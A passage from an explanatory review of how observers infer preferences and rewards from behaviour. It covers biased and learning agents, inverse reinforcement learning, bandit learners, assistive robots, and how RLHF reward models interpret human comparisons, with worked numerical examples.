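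This proves that some strange pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but not that they are simpler than the intended one. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour simulates their real values and flawed planning. The indifferent planner would have to contain that whole program and a few instructions for repackaging it, so it would be slightly longer.

Even a small difference in length can matter, because in the usual version of the simplicity rule each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If the mirror image needed 10 extra bits, the observer would favour the intended pair by 1,024 to 1. No later observation would change those odds, because both pairs always predict the same behaviour. But the size and direction of the difference depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In a language with equally short commands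 for "find the largest" and "find the smallest", the rule would give little or no reason to reject the anti-rational agent.

To show that the strange pairs are simpler than the intended pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also have to argue that the intended pair contains a lot of information that is not in the policy. They call their arguments for this "mostly qualitative" and end with a conjecture.

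The intricacy of biases does not support the argument that the intended pair is more complex than the policy, because any program that reproduces the biased behaviour must already include the same details. For example, the social security numbers in Ariely's experiment affected students' bids for some goods more than for others, and a program that reproduces those bids must include that difference.

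A stronger argument is that a program could simulate a student's bids perfectly without marking the effect of the number as a mistake. Marking it as one requires information that the bids do not contain. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais problems, which test the independence axiom, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to the long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule, though they accept that this is not proof.

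These disagreements make the conjecture plausible for the details of human error. They are weaker evidence that the basic direction of people's values is complicated to specify, since almost nobody thinks people are trying to make their own lives as bad as possible. An observer might rule out that possibility with one short assumption and still be unsure whether a particular purchase was a mistake.

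Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree with one another. The theorem applies to people too, so they must already share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

### Stating what counts as a mistake

Some economists state such assumptions openly. In 2007 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that an observer can identify some mistakes from behaviour by making a modest assumption about what the agent cares about. Suppose a gambler sees a fair coin land heads several times in a row, then pays £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if the next toss is tails. If she is not risk-seeking and cares only about the money, she must think that tails has at least a 60 per cent chance. The true chance is 50 per cent, so her purchase is a mistake. Without the assumption about her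 tastes, the observer could not rule out that she enjoys winning on tails, in which case buying the ticket might not be a mistake.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to judge people's welfare without first deciding what their true preferences are. In their framework, an option X is unambiguously better than Y for an agent if the agent never chooses Y when X is available, in any situation the observer treats as relevant. If the agent picks X in one such situation and Y in another, the framework leaves the two unranked, so the ranking is partial and may not settle every question about welfare.

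The observer can sharpen the ranking by discarding situations where there is evidence that the agent misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Their choice is not evidence that they wanted to be hit. Someone still has to decide which situations to discard, and other cases are more contentious. If people make the same mistake in every situation, their choices will be consistent, and an observer using this framework will treat the mistake as a preference unless other evidence reveals the error.

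### Inferring biases along with preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) let an observer infer which of several kinds of error an agent is making. One of these is hyperbolic discounting, which makes people especially impatient about the near future. In a simple form, an agent divides a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. The agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since 100 is more than 110/2. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the 30th day arrives, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

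A naive agent does not foresee this change, while a sophisticated one does. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people walking to lunch. One takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café but naively expected to resist temptation. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would.

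The observer starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error, and considers agents who are naive, sophisticated or not subject to the bias. Bayes' rule then shows which combinations best explain the route, and several may fit. If a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, the second walker may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The observer keeps both explanations and assigns each a probability.

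Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the facts and had earlier chosen the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the visit to the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the long way round.
- The second gave no such background. The 71 participants wrote their own explanations, and most often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The model also rated these above temptation, which could explain the routes only if the utilities were within a narrow range.
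- In the third, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed.

The third result shows that people do not simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but 27 of 50 participants (54 per cent) is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. All three experiments also used human judgement as the standard, so they show that the model and the participants make similar assumptions about error, but not whether those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

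The method avoids the theorem by limiting the planners it considers. It excludes agents that try to minimise their utility and any human bias that the researchers did not think of, so it may attribute the effects of such a bias to preferences or random error.

Later researchers have used more detailed models of how people choose. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study context effects. In their example, 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent prefer London, and both trips include free coffee. Adding a trip to London without coffee might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40 per cent, even though no one has a reason to choose the new trip.

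A softmax rule with fixed utilities cannot produce that increase. In De Peuter and colleagues' model, people have fixed utilities but perceive them imprecisely, so they also compare the trips feature by feature. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and the person treats this as evidence that London with coffee is good. The researchers tested a version of the model in which the features of the available options also affect how much weight people give each feature. On three large sets of human choices, about hotels, voting districts and property, it reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 4 to 7 per cent compared with a softmax rule. A simpler model of context effects did best on a fourth set, about cars.

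De Peuter and colleagues assume that the fixed utilities exist, but better predictions do not establish this. A model with shifting preferences, in which a third trip changes how much someone actually wants to see London, might predict the same choices.

### Learning the biases from data

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a machine could learn an agent's planner instead of relying on a researcher's list of biases. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid and had known flaws, such as short-sightedness.

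The machine still needed some assumption to get started. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards for some tasks. It learned how the agent turned those rewards into actions, then used that to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the other version, it started by assuming the agent planned almost optimally, then adjusted both the planner and the reward to fit the agent's behaviour.

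Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the machine had to represent the planner with a neural network that only approximated good planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already knew about human biases.

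A better neural network could reduce the approximation error, but it would still need an assumption. Starting with a near-rational model of the agent works only if the agent is close to rational, and using tasks with known rewards requires that the agent make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Researchers can pay people to win a game and study their errors, but someone who plans three moves ahead at chess may plan differently when choosing a pension.

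### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much a small error in the model could distort the estimated reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in a series of papers from 2023. They found that even if an agent's mistakes do not follow the softmax formula, a reward inferred with the softmax model will still lead to the right actions in the same environment, as long as the agent picks its best action more often than any other in every situation. This condition does not hold for someone who usually gives in to temptation.

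In 2024 Skalse and Abate asked how far behaviour could depart from the model assumed in inverse reinforcement learning before the error in the inferred reward exceeded a given limit. They concluded that even a mild error in the model, including in an assumed quantity such as the discount factor, can lead to a very large error in the reward.

The earlier agent that can stay in or move between states A and B, and earns 1 in B and nothing in A whatever it does, shows how this can happen. An observer who knows the reward for staying can work out the reward for moving, but the answer depends on the discount factor γ that the observer assumes:

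| Assumed γ | Inferred reward for moving from A | Inferred reward for moving from B | Predicted chance of "stay" in A if its destinations are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.90 (correct) | 0 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.95 | −1 | 2 | 91% |
| 0.99 | −9 | 10 | Over 99% |

Every row reproduces the agent's original behaviour exactly. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.99 would think that the agent hated moving from A and loved moving from B, when it doesn't care about moving at all. The error grows with the assumed discount factor because a more patient agent would value the future benefits of being in B much more highly. To explain why the agent doesn't go there more often, the observer has to conclude, wrongly, that it strongly dislikes the journey.

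A good fit therefore does not show that the model of the agent is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under the softmax model, some reward function will explain any behaviour in which the agent sometimes takes each available action. If the agent does not choose according to that model, the calculation still gives a definite reward function, but it need not be the agent's own.

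Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) showed that small, specially constructed biases can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large. But they also found conditions under which that error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the agent, so that improving the model brings the observer closer to the right reward. Roughly, the likelihood of the observed behaviour must have a single clear peak as the reward varies. Many rewards explain the behaviour of the agent in A and B equally well, so it does not meet this condition unless the observer adds an assumption, such as a known reward for staying.

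## What can be proved about watching a learning agent

A learning agent makes fewer mistakes as it gains experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer is certain to learn by watching such an agent without seeing its rewards. They prove that the observer may find out the value of every action or only which action is best, depending on how the agent learns.

### Two kinds of learner

Suppose a viewer picks one genre every evening, and each genre has a fixed value to her between 0 and 1. Her regret is the total value she has missed by not picking the best genre every time. Say thrillers are worth 1, comedies 0.6 and documentaries 0. If she watches a documentary, a comedy, a thriller, another comedy and then two thrillers, her regret is 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 1.8.

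A no-regret learner is an agent whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so its average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The total can still keep rising. For example, if it equals the square root of the number of choices, it rises from 10 after 100 choices to 100 after 10,000, while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Any agent that meets this condition is a no-regret learner, however it learns.

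The other kind of agent, a converging softmax learner, estimates every action's value and applies the softmax rule to those estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the largest error in the agent's estimates in each round and add these errors up. They assume that the total after T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T.

A softmax learner with a fixed β is not a no-regret learner. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β is 1, an agent that knows both values exactly still picks the worse action 27 per cent of the time, so its regret rises by an average of 0.27 per round indefinitely. These repeated mistakes are useful to the observer because their frequency depends on how much worse the second action is.

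### Scoring the observer's guesses

In each round the observer guesses the value of every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the guesses in several ways:

- The best-response distance is the value someone would lose by taking the action that the observer ranks highest.
- The KL (Kullback–Leibler) distance compares the softmax choices that the guessed values would produce with those that the true values would produce. It is zero if they match.
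- The largest error is the biggest difference between the guessed and true values of any action.

They add up each score over all rounds and count the observer as successful if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

An observer who guesses 1 for thrillers and 0 for everything else has a best-response distance of zero for the viewer above, since thrillers are her favourite. The largest error is 0.6, because comedies are worth 0.6 to her and the observer guessed 0. That error would matter if the service lost its thrillers and had to recommend something else.

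### The best action and nothing more

Suppose an agent has two actions and always picks action 1. Both actions may be worth 1 to it, or action 1 may be worth 1 and action 2 worth 0. In either case, the agent has no regret and the observer sees the same record, so the observer has to make the same guesses.

If the observer guesses g for the value of action 2, the error is |1 − g| in the first case and |g| in the second. These add up to at least 1, whatever g is. Over T rounds, the two total errors add up to at least T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. This holds for any method of guessing, however much data the observer has.

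Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an agent of this kind to prove that no observer can guarantee a shrinking average error for every no-regret learner. The same problem arises with the KL distance. With β at 1, a softmax agent would split its choices equally under the first set of values and 73 to 27 under the second, so no single prediction can be close to both.

This agent never tried action 2, so it may have done well only by luck. An agent that has to do well whatever the values are must try both actions, but it can still reveal very little about the values. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent. Out of a million choices, it makes roughly the first 10,000 at random, then commits to whichever action has given the best average reward. Its average regret shrinks towards zero for any set of values. But its random choices do not depend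 on the values, and its final commitment reveals only which action came out ahead.

Finding the best action is easy by comparison. In each round, the observer guesses 1 for the action the agent took last time and 0 for every other action. Someone who follows these guesses makes the agent's own choices one round late. If the observer's first guess was a documentary, following the guesses for the viewer above would lose 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.8. The first round can lose at most 1, and the later rounds repeat losses that the agent has already suffered, so

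best-response distance ≤ 1 + f(T)

where f(T) is now the limit on the agent's regret. If f(T) is √T, the average loss is at most 0.11 after 100 rounds and about 0.01 after 10,000.

The observer's guess changes whenever the agent experiments, but the observer can get one final answer by taking its most common guess. With k actions, that guess must have appeared in at least T/k of the T rounds. If it falls short of the best action by d, it contributed at least d × T/k to the total loss, so d is at most k × (1 + f(T)) / T. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.03.

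For sequences of decisions, the observer can copy the agent's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound equal to the number of states plus f(T), which allows a loss of 1 for the first guess in each state. This allowance is too small when a wrong action cannot be undone. If the first choice leads permanently either to a state worth 1 per round or to one worth 0, an observer who guesses wrong would lose 1 in every later round.

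### Averaging the choices of a softmax learner

A converging softmax learner reveals much more. The observer works out the share p(a) of past choices that went to each action, then finds the values that would make a softmax agent choose in those proportions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy. With two actions, it gives

estimated gap in value = (1/β) × ln(p₁ / p₂)

If β is 1 and the true values of the two actions are 1 and 0, an agent that knows these values picks action 1 about 73.1 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent starts with equal estimates for the two actions, so that its first 20 choices are random, and then learns the true values. After 100 choices, it is expected to have picked action 1 0.5 × 20 + 0.731 × 80 = 68.5 times. The inferred gap between the two values is then ln(68.5 / 31.5), or about 0.78, instead of 1. After 1,000 choices, the expected share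 is 72.6 per cent and the inferred gap is about 0.98. The observer doesn't need to identify the early choices, because the later ones increasingly outnumber them.

Actual frequencies also vary by chance. In this example, chance typically moves the inferred gap by about 0.21 after 100 choices, about as much as the early random choices distort it. After 1,000 choices, chance typically moves the gap by about 0.07, three times the remaining distortion.

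Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sources of error. They fix the sum of the values, since choices reveal only differences. With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in round t is at most

(2 / βκ) × √[2 ln(2k(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)] + f(t − 1) / [κ(t − 1)]

Here κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the observed shares or in the choices of an agent that knows the true values. The proof has three steps:

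1. The observed shares differ from the agent's average choice probabilities only by chance, which produces the square root in the first term.
2. An error in the agent's estimates changes its choice probabilities by at most β/2 times as much. Its average probabilities therefore approach those of an agent that knows the true values.
3. The observer takes logarithms to turn probabilities back into values. This multiplies the error by up to 2/(βκ).

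If f grows like √T and κ stays above some fixed level, the total error grows only slightly faster than √T. The average error therefore shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is loose for short records. In the two-action example, f(T) never exceeds 10, because the agent's estimates are each wrong by 0.5 for 20 rounds. After 1,000 choices, the bound on the error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.2, which is larger than the gap between the actions. After 100,000 choices, the bound is about 0.13.

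For sequences of decisions, the same strategy estimates the Q-values of the actions in each state, with more weight on states that the agent visits often. An observer who wants to infer the underlying rewards still faces the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for agents that have finished learning.

### How much depends on the assumptions

**Rarely chosen actions.** When two actions are about equally common, misjudging a share as 49.5 per cent instead of 50 changes the inferred gap by only 0.02 if β is 1. Misjudging a share of 1 per cent as 0.5 per cent changes it by 0.70. Agents that choose more carefully are therefore harder to read. If β is 5, an agent that knows the true values picks the worse action only once in about 149 choices, and its 20 early random choices distort the estimate for much longer:

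| Total choices, including 20 at random | Inferred gap if β is 1 | Inferred gap if β is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The true gap is 1 throughout. The bound also covers only errors made after the agent has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave out a long initial period when there are many actions, as on a film service.

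The agent's estimates have to converge for every action, including those it seldom takes. This rules out incomplete learning, because a mistaken belief about an action the agent never tries adds the same error in every round, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Under the softmax rule, the observer has to know β, because choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap in value. Assuming β is 2 when it is really 1 would halve every inferred gap. A real agent may also experiment less as it becomes more confident, so β would rise over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider perfect softmax choice unrealistic for people, because an agent would have to estimate every value perfectly and then choose imperfectly in exactly the right proportions.

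Two conjectures remain open. The first is that some other method could keep the total KL distance for a softmax learner to around β√(kT), with no penalty for rarely chosen actions. The second is that a similar limit, multiplied by some power of the numbers of states and actions, holds for sequences of decisions.

The paper also states that any limit on the KL distance would apply to the best-response distance, up to a constant factor. Its printed proof supports a weaker result: a total KL distance of f(T) limits the loss to around √(T × f(T)). The loss can exceed the stated limit when actions are nearly tied. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, an observer who ranks them the wrong way round loses 0.1 per round and, with β at 1, has a KL distance of about 0.005. If they differ by 0.01, the loss is ten times smaller but the KL distance is a hundred times smaller. If the KL total grew like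 √T, the average loss would therefore still shrink, but more slowly than the paper states.

### Improvement as evidence

An observer who knows how an agent learns can use the timing of its choices, as well as their frequency, to infer its reward function. In 1998, Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could work out a reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. Guo and colleagues answered this question for bandit problems.

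One of their agents, a successive eliminator, tries every remaining option in turn. It drops an option once its average reward falls behind the best by more than 2C, where C is a margin for chance that shrinks as the agent gathers evidence:

C = √(2 ln T / number of tries so far)

When the agent drops an option, the observer can infer that the gap has just reached 2C. With T at 10,000, an option dropped after 295 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,179 tries is about 0.25 worse. Although the observer never sees a reward, their error shrinks almost as fast as if they had seen every one. Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for UCB (upper confidence bound), a method in which the agent always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate.

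They also prove that no observer can do much better. If the agent tries an inferior option n times, the error in its estimated value cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, so an agent that tries inferior options more often is easier to learn from. For an efficient agent, the number of such tries grows only roughly as the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand choices to a million would cut this minimum error by only about 29 per cent.

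Guo and colleagues' result does not contradict the one about no-regret learners, because it assumes that the observer knows the agent's rule. An observer who knows the type of rule but not the size of its margins can still recover the relative gaps, such as one option being twice as far behind as another. Knowing the rule is realistic when the agent is a computer program, but less so when it is a person trying films, who does not follow a published formula. Guo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated search for the best way to charge a battery, and the method's estimates of battery lifetime improved as the search went on.

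Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, relax this requirement and try to recover what the agent currently believes about the gaps, which may differ from the truth. Their agents choose at random, favouring options that are likely to be the best given what they have seen so far. In their model, each try reduces the agent's uncertainty by an amount that does not depend on the reward, so an observer who knows the agent's initial beliefs can calculate its current uncertainty from its choices alone. The observer then uses this uncertainty and the probability of each choice to work out the believed gaps.

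However, a single choice does not reveal the agent's choice probabilities. In one simulation, the agent makes 500 to 2,000 choices with the same probabilities before it updates its beliefs, which few people would do. The method also becomes unreliable as the agent settles on one option, because it then behaves almost the same whether it believes the gap between the options is large or very large.

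For sequences of decisions, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine a French visitor watching his Japanese friend learn a board game from her grandfather. The visitor speaks no Japanese, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how her play improves. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves by evaluating her current policy π₁ and then adopting a new policy π₂ that applies the softmax rule to the resulting Q-values. An observer who knows both policies, β, γ and how the environment works can calculate a reward function:

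R(s, a) = (1/β) × {ln π₂(a | s) + γE[D(s′)]}

D(s′) is the KL divergence between the old and new policies in the next state. This formula recovers the true reward only up to a shaping term, as is also the case when an observer learns from an expert. Watching one improvement is therefore enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but it may not show which policy would be best for the agent in a different one.

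In a small grid world, the learner scored 0.72 after one improvement, and an agent trained on the recovered reward scored the maximum of 5.68. When the observer had only samples of behaviour, it outscored the learner on average in three of four tests, but scored slightly lower than a learner that used Q-learning (3.65 against 3.99).

Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on four simulated robots. They scored the observer on a scale where the learner's first observed policy was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots, but −0.99 on a one-legged hopper. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that falling was rewarding. The successes show that the recovered rewards were useful, but the observer also had an advantage because it began by copying the learner's last policy and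 then trained on its own, whereas the learner had stopped early.

Later methods make different assumptions about how the agent improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, and that the observer can see the policy's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires observing only states and actions, but the observer must also know the agent's learning rate.

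Knowing how the values of different actions are related can also make up for not knowing how the agent learns. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much advertisers value a click by assuming only that the advertisers are no-regret learners. Suppose a low bid usually brings 10 clicks for £20 and a high bid brings 15 clicks for £60. The low bid is better for an advertiser who values a click at less than £8, so an advertiser who settles on the low bid probably values a click at less than that. The impossibility result for no-regret learners does not apply here because one unknown number, the value of a click, determines the value of every bid, whereas no such formula connects the values of film genres.

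### Acting as well as watching

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by influencing the agent. Earlier research had shown that even limited influence can help. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), Yao, Li and colleagues study a recommender that offers one item at a time and observes only whether the user accepts it. The user rejects an item only if her experience shows that another is clearly better, so a rejection reveals more than an acceptance, which may mean only that she is still curious.

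Yao and colleagues prove that the recommender can find the best item, but that it needs many more interactions to be confident of its choice than if it could see the user's rewards. For a typical user in their model, the number of interactions grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. With visible rewards, it would grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 100 times as many interactions when the recommender sees only acceptances and rejections, but would take only about twice as many if it saw the rewards.

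The observer has more control in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a person asks a robot for an option, the robot decides which option to provide, and the person receives a reward that the robot never sees.

A robot that assumes the person already knows what they want can make things worse. Suppose someone knows the bus well but has had two unlucky Uber rides, and now always asks for the bus. A robot that provides whatever the person requests most often will soon provide only the bus. The person then learns nothing more about Uber and keeps asking for the bus. Chan and colleagues prove that such a person and robot can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

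A better robot usually provides the option that the person has requested most often. It also provides every option from time to time, regardless of what the person requests, and does this less and less often but never stops. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret then shrinks to zero, as long as the person most often requests the option that has given them the best average reward so far. This robot ensures that the person keeps learning, whereas an observer who only watches has to assume it.

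They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Every reward was 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the learner's total reward:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows this | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
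| Repeats an option after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who switches options after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each request shows the robot whether the last option succeeded. The robot can then do the planning itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and robot together can in principle do as well as the best possible learner. The nearly optimal planner had little to gain from help, and did slightly worse with it because the robot's training was imperfect.

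The learner in the first row benefited only when the robot had the right model of how it learned; knowing that it was learning was not enough. Chan and colleagues used no human participants, and they say it is important to study the learning strategies people actually use.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer who can pay a no-regret learner can recover the differences in value between all its actions without knowing its learning strategy. In the earlier example of the agent that always picks action 1, the observer could offer it 0.5 each time it picks action 2. If the actions are equally good, the payment makes action 2 better by 0.5, and the agent has to switch eventually or its regret will grow in every round. If action 2 is worth 1 less than action 1 before the payment, the agent will stay with action 1.

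The observer cannot rely on raising the payment until the agent switches, because a learning agent also responds to past payments. An agent that has done unusually well so far can ignore a new offer for a long time and still count as a no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the observer keep adjusting the payments to minimize the agent's total reward while the agent tries to maximize it. The average payments gradually approach the amounts that would make the agent indifferent between its actions. If thrillers, comedies and documentaries are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to the agent, the average payments approach 0, 0.4 and 1, up to a constant added to all three. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

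*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends the use of payments to games in which players lack some information, and again recovers only differences in utility. These theorems assume that a payment adds a fixed amount to utilities that do not otherwise change. With people, the payments might also alter the tastes the observer is trying to measure, as market prices did in the experiments by Tufano and by Isoni and colleagues.

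## AI systems that learn values from people's choices

Film services, chatbots and personal assistants act on estimates of what people want, and much of the evidence for those estimates comes from people's choices. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how recommenders came to depend on behaviour logs. In the mid-2000s, most recommenders looked for items related to what a user had searched for or bought. Platforms later turned to signals such as how long someone stays on an item, whether they finish it, and whether they share or comment on it. These signals are far more plentiful than ratings, don't depend on how each person interprets a rating scale, and record what users do instead of what they say.

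Developers of language models often ask people for comparisons instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

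### From a comparison to a reward

The standard model of a comparison gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1. Training fits the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, but as with any softmax choice, it can determine only the differences between rewards.

The formula makes the rater's choice depend on the true rewards of the two answers. It therefore implicitly assumes that the rater already knows how good each answer would be, apart from random error, although often the rater has only read the answers.

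Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe, and the language model offers one for tomato soup and one for celeriac. The rater would get a utility of 2 from eating the tomato soup and 4 from the celeriac. If she knew this, she would pick the celeriac recipe 88 per cent of the time. But she has never eaten celeriac and expects to get only 1 from it, so she picks the tomato recipe 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learns that tomato is better by 1, when celeriac is better by 2. Collecting comparisons from 10,000 raters with the same expectation would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The same thing can happen with a savings plan or software whose faults show up months later.

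Raters may also have no preference to report. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually make raters choose, even when the answers seem impossible to compare. Suppose a rater is torn between a kind answer and a frank one and picks each half the time, so the reward model gives both the same reward. If the language model then improves the kind answer enough to raise its reward by 0.5, the formula predicts that she will pick it 62 per cent of the time. But she may still be torn, because the improvement does not help her weigh kindness against frankness. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing such choices makes a person's choices look irrational, since she may reverse herself when shown the same pair again.

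### What human comparisons measure

Even people who know the rewards may not compare options the way the formula assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, called segments. The standard model adds up the rewards within each segment and applies the formula to the totals. Knox and colleagues proposed using regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point.

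For example, a delivery van might lose 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, four steps away. In one segment, it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another, it drives two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. But after the first segment the van can still finish with the best possible score of −4, while after the second it can do no better than −8. The segments' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98 per cent of the time.

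The standard model can also predict the same comparisons for reward functions that lead to different behavior. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the totals for any two segments of equal length would still differ by the same amount, so the predicted comparisons would not change. Yet a van trained on the second reward function would avoid its destination to keep collecting points. Comparisons based on totals may therefore fail to identify a reward function whose best policies are the right ones. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify one.

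To see which model fits people better, the researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step usually cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

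| Model | Average prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the standard model, but neither predicted them well. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The standard model's success depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

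The participants had learned the rewards in advance, so the experiment shows how people use values they already know, not whether raters know how good an unfamiliar option would be. The regret model requires raters to know more, since they have to recognise the best available behaviour as well as judge what they see. Knox and colleagues made the best route in the game hard to spot, but the regret model still predicted participants' choices better.

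Later experiments changed people's comparisons without changing the rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed 39 participants each segment's total reward and 43 its regret, while 42 saw neither. No one was told to use the numbers, but the comparisons of each group that saw a number came to agree more with it. Training people to compare by total reward or by regret also shifted their comparisons, with ten participants in each group. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some settings. Training people to use regret in the delivery game made no detectable difference when they moved to a new game about a spaceship, perhaps because they were tired.

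Two groups with identical rewards can therefore give a reward model different data. The researchers set the rewards in these experiments, so the interventions changed what people reported, and there is no reason to think they changed anyone's tastes. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell a change in what people report from a change in their tastes, especially if people construct some preferences as they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which raters overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train an AI system, and conclude that ratings are better understood as survey answers than as observations of stable preferences.

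In most RLHF for language models, raters compare single answers, which are segments of one step. The two models then make the same predictions but interpret the reward model's score differently. The score could measure the benefit of the answer itself, or how good a choice the answer was given everything that follows. A finished essay might score higher than a lesson in essay-writing if only the answer's own benefit counts, and lower if what follows counts too. The comparisons alone are not enough to tell which the rater had in mind.

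### A game in which only the person knows the rewards

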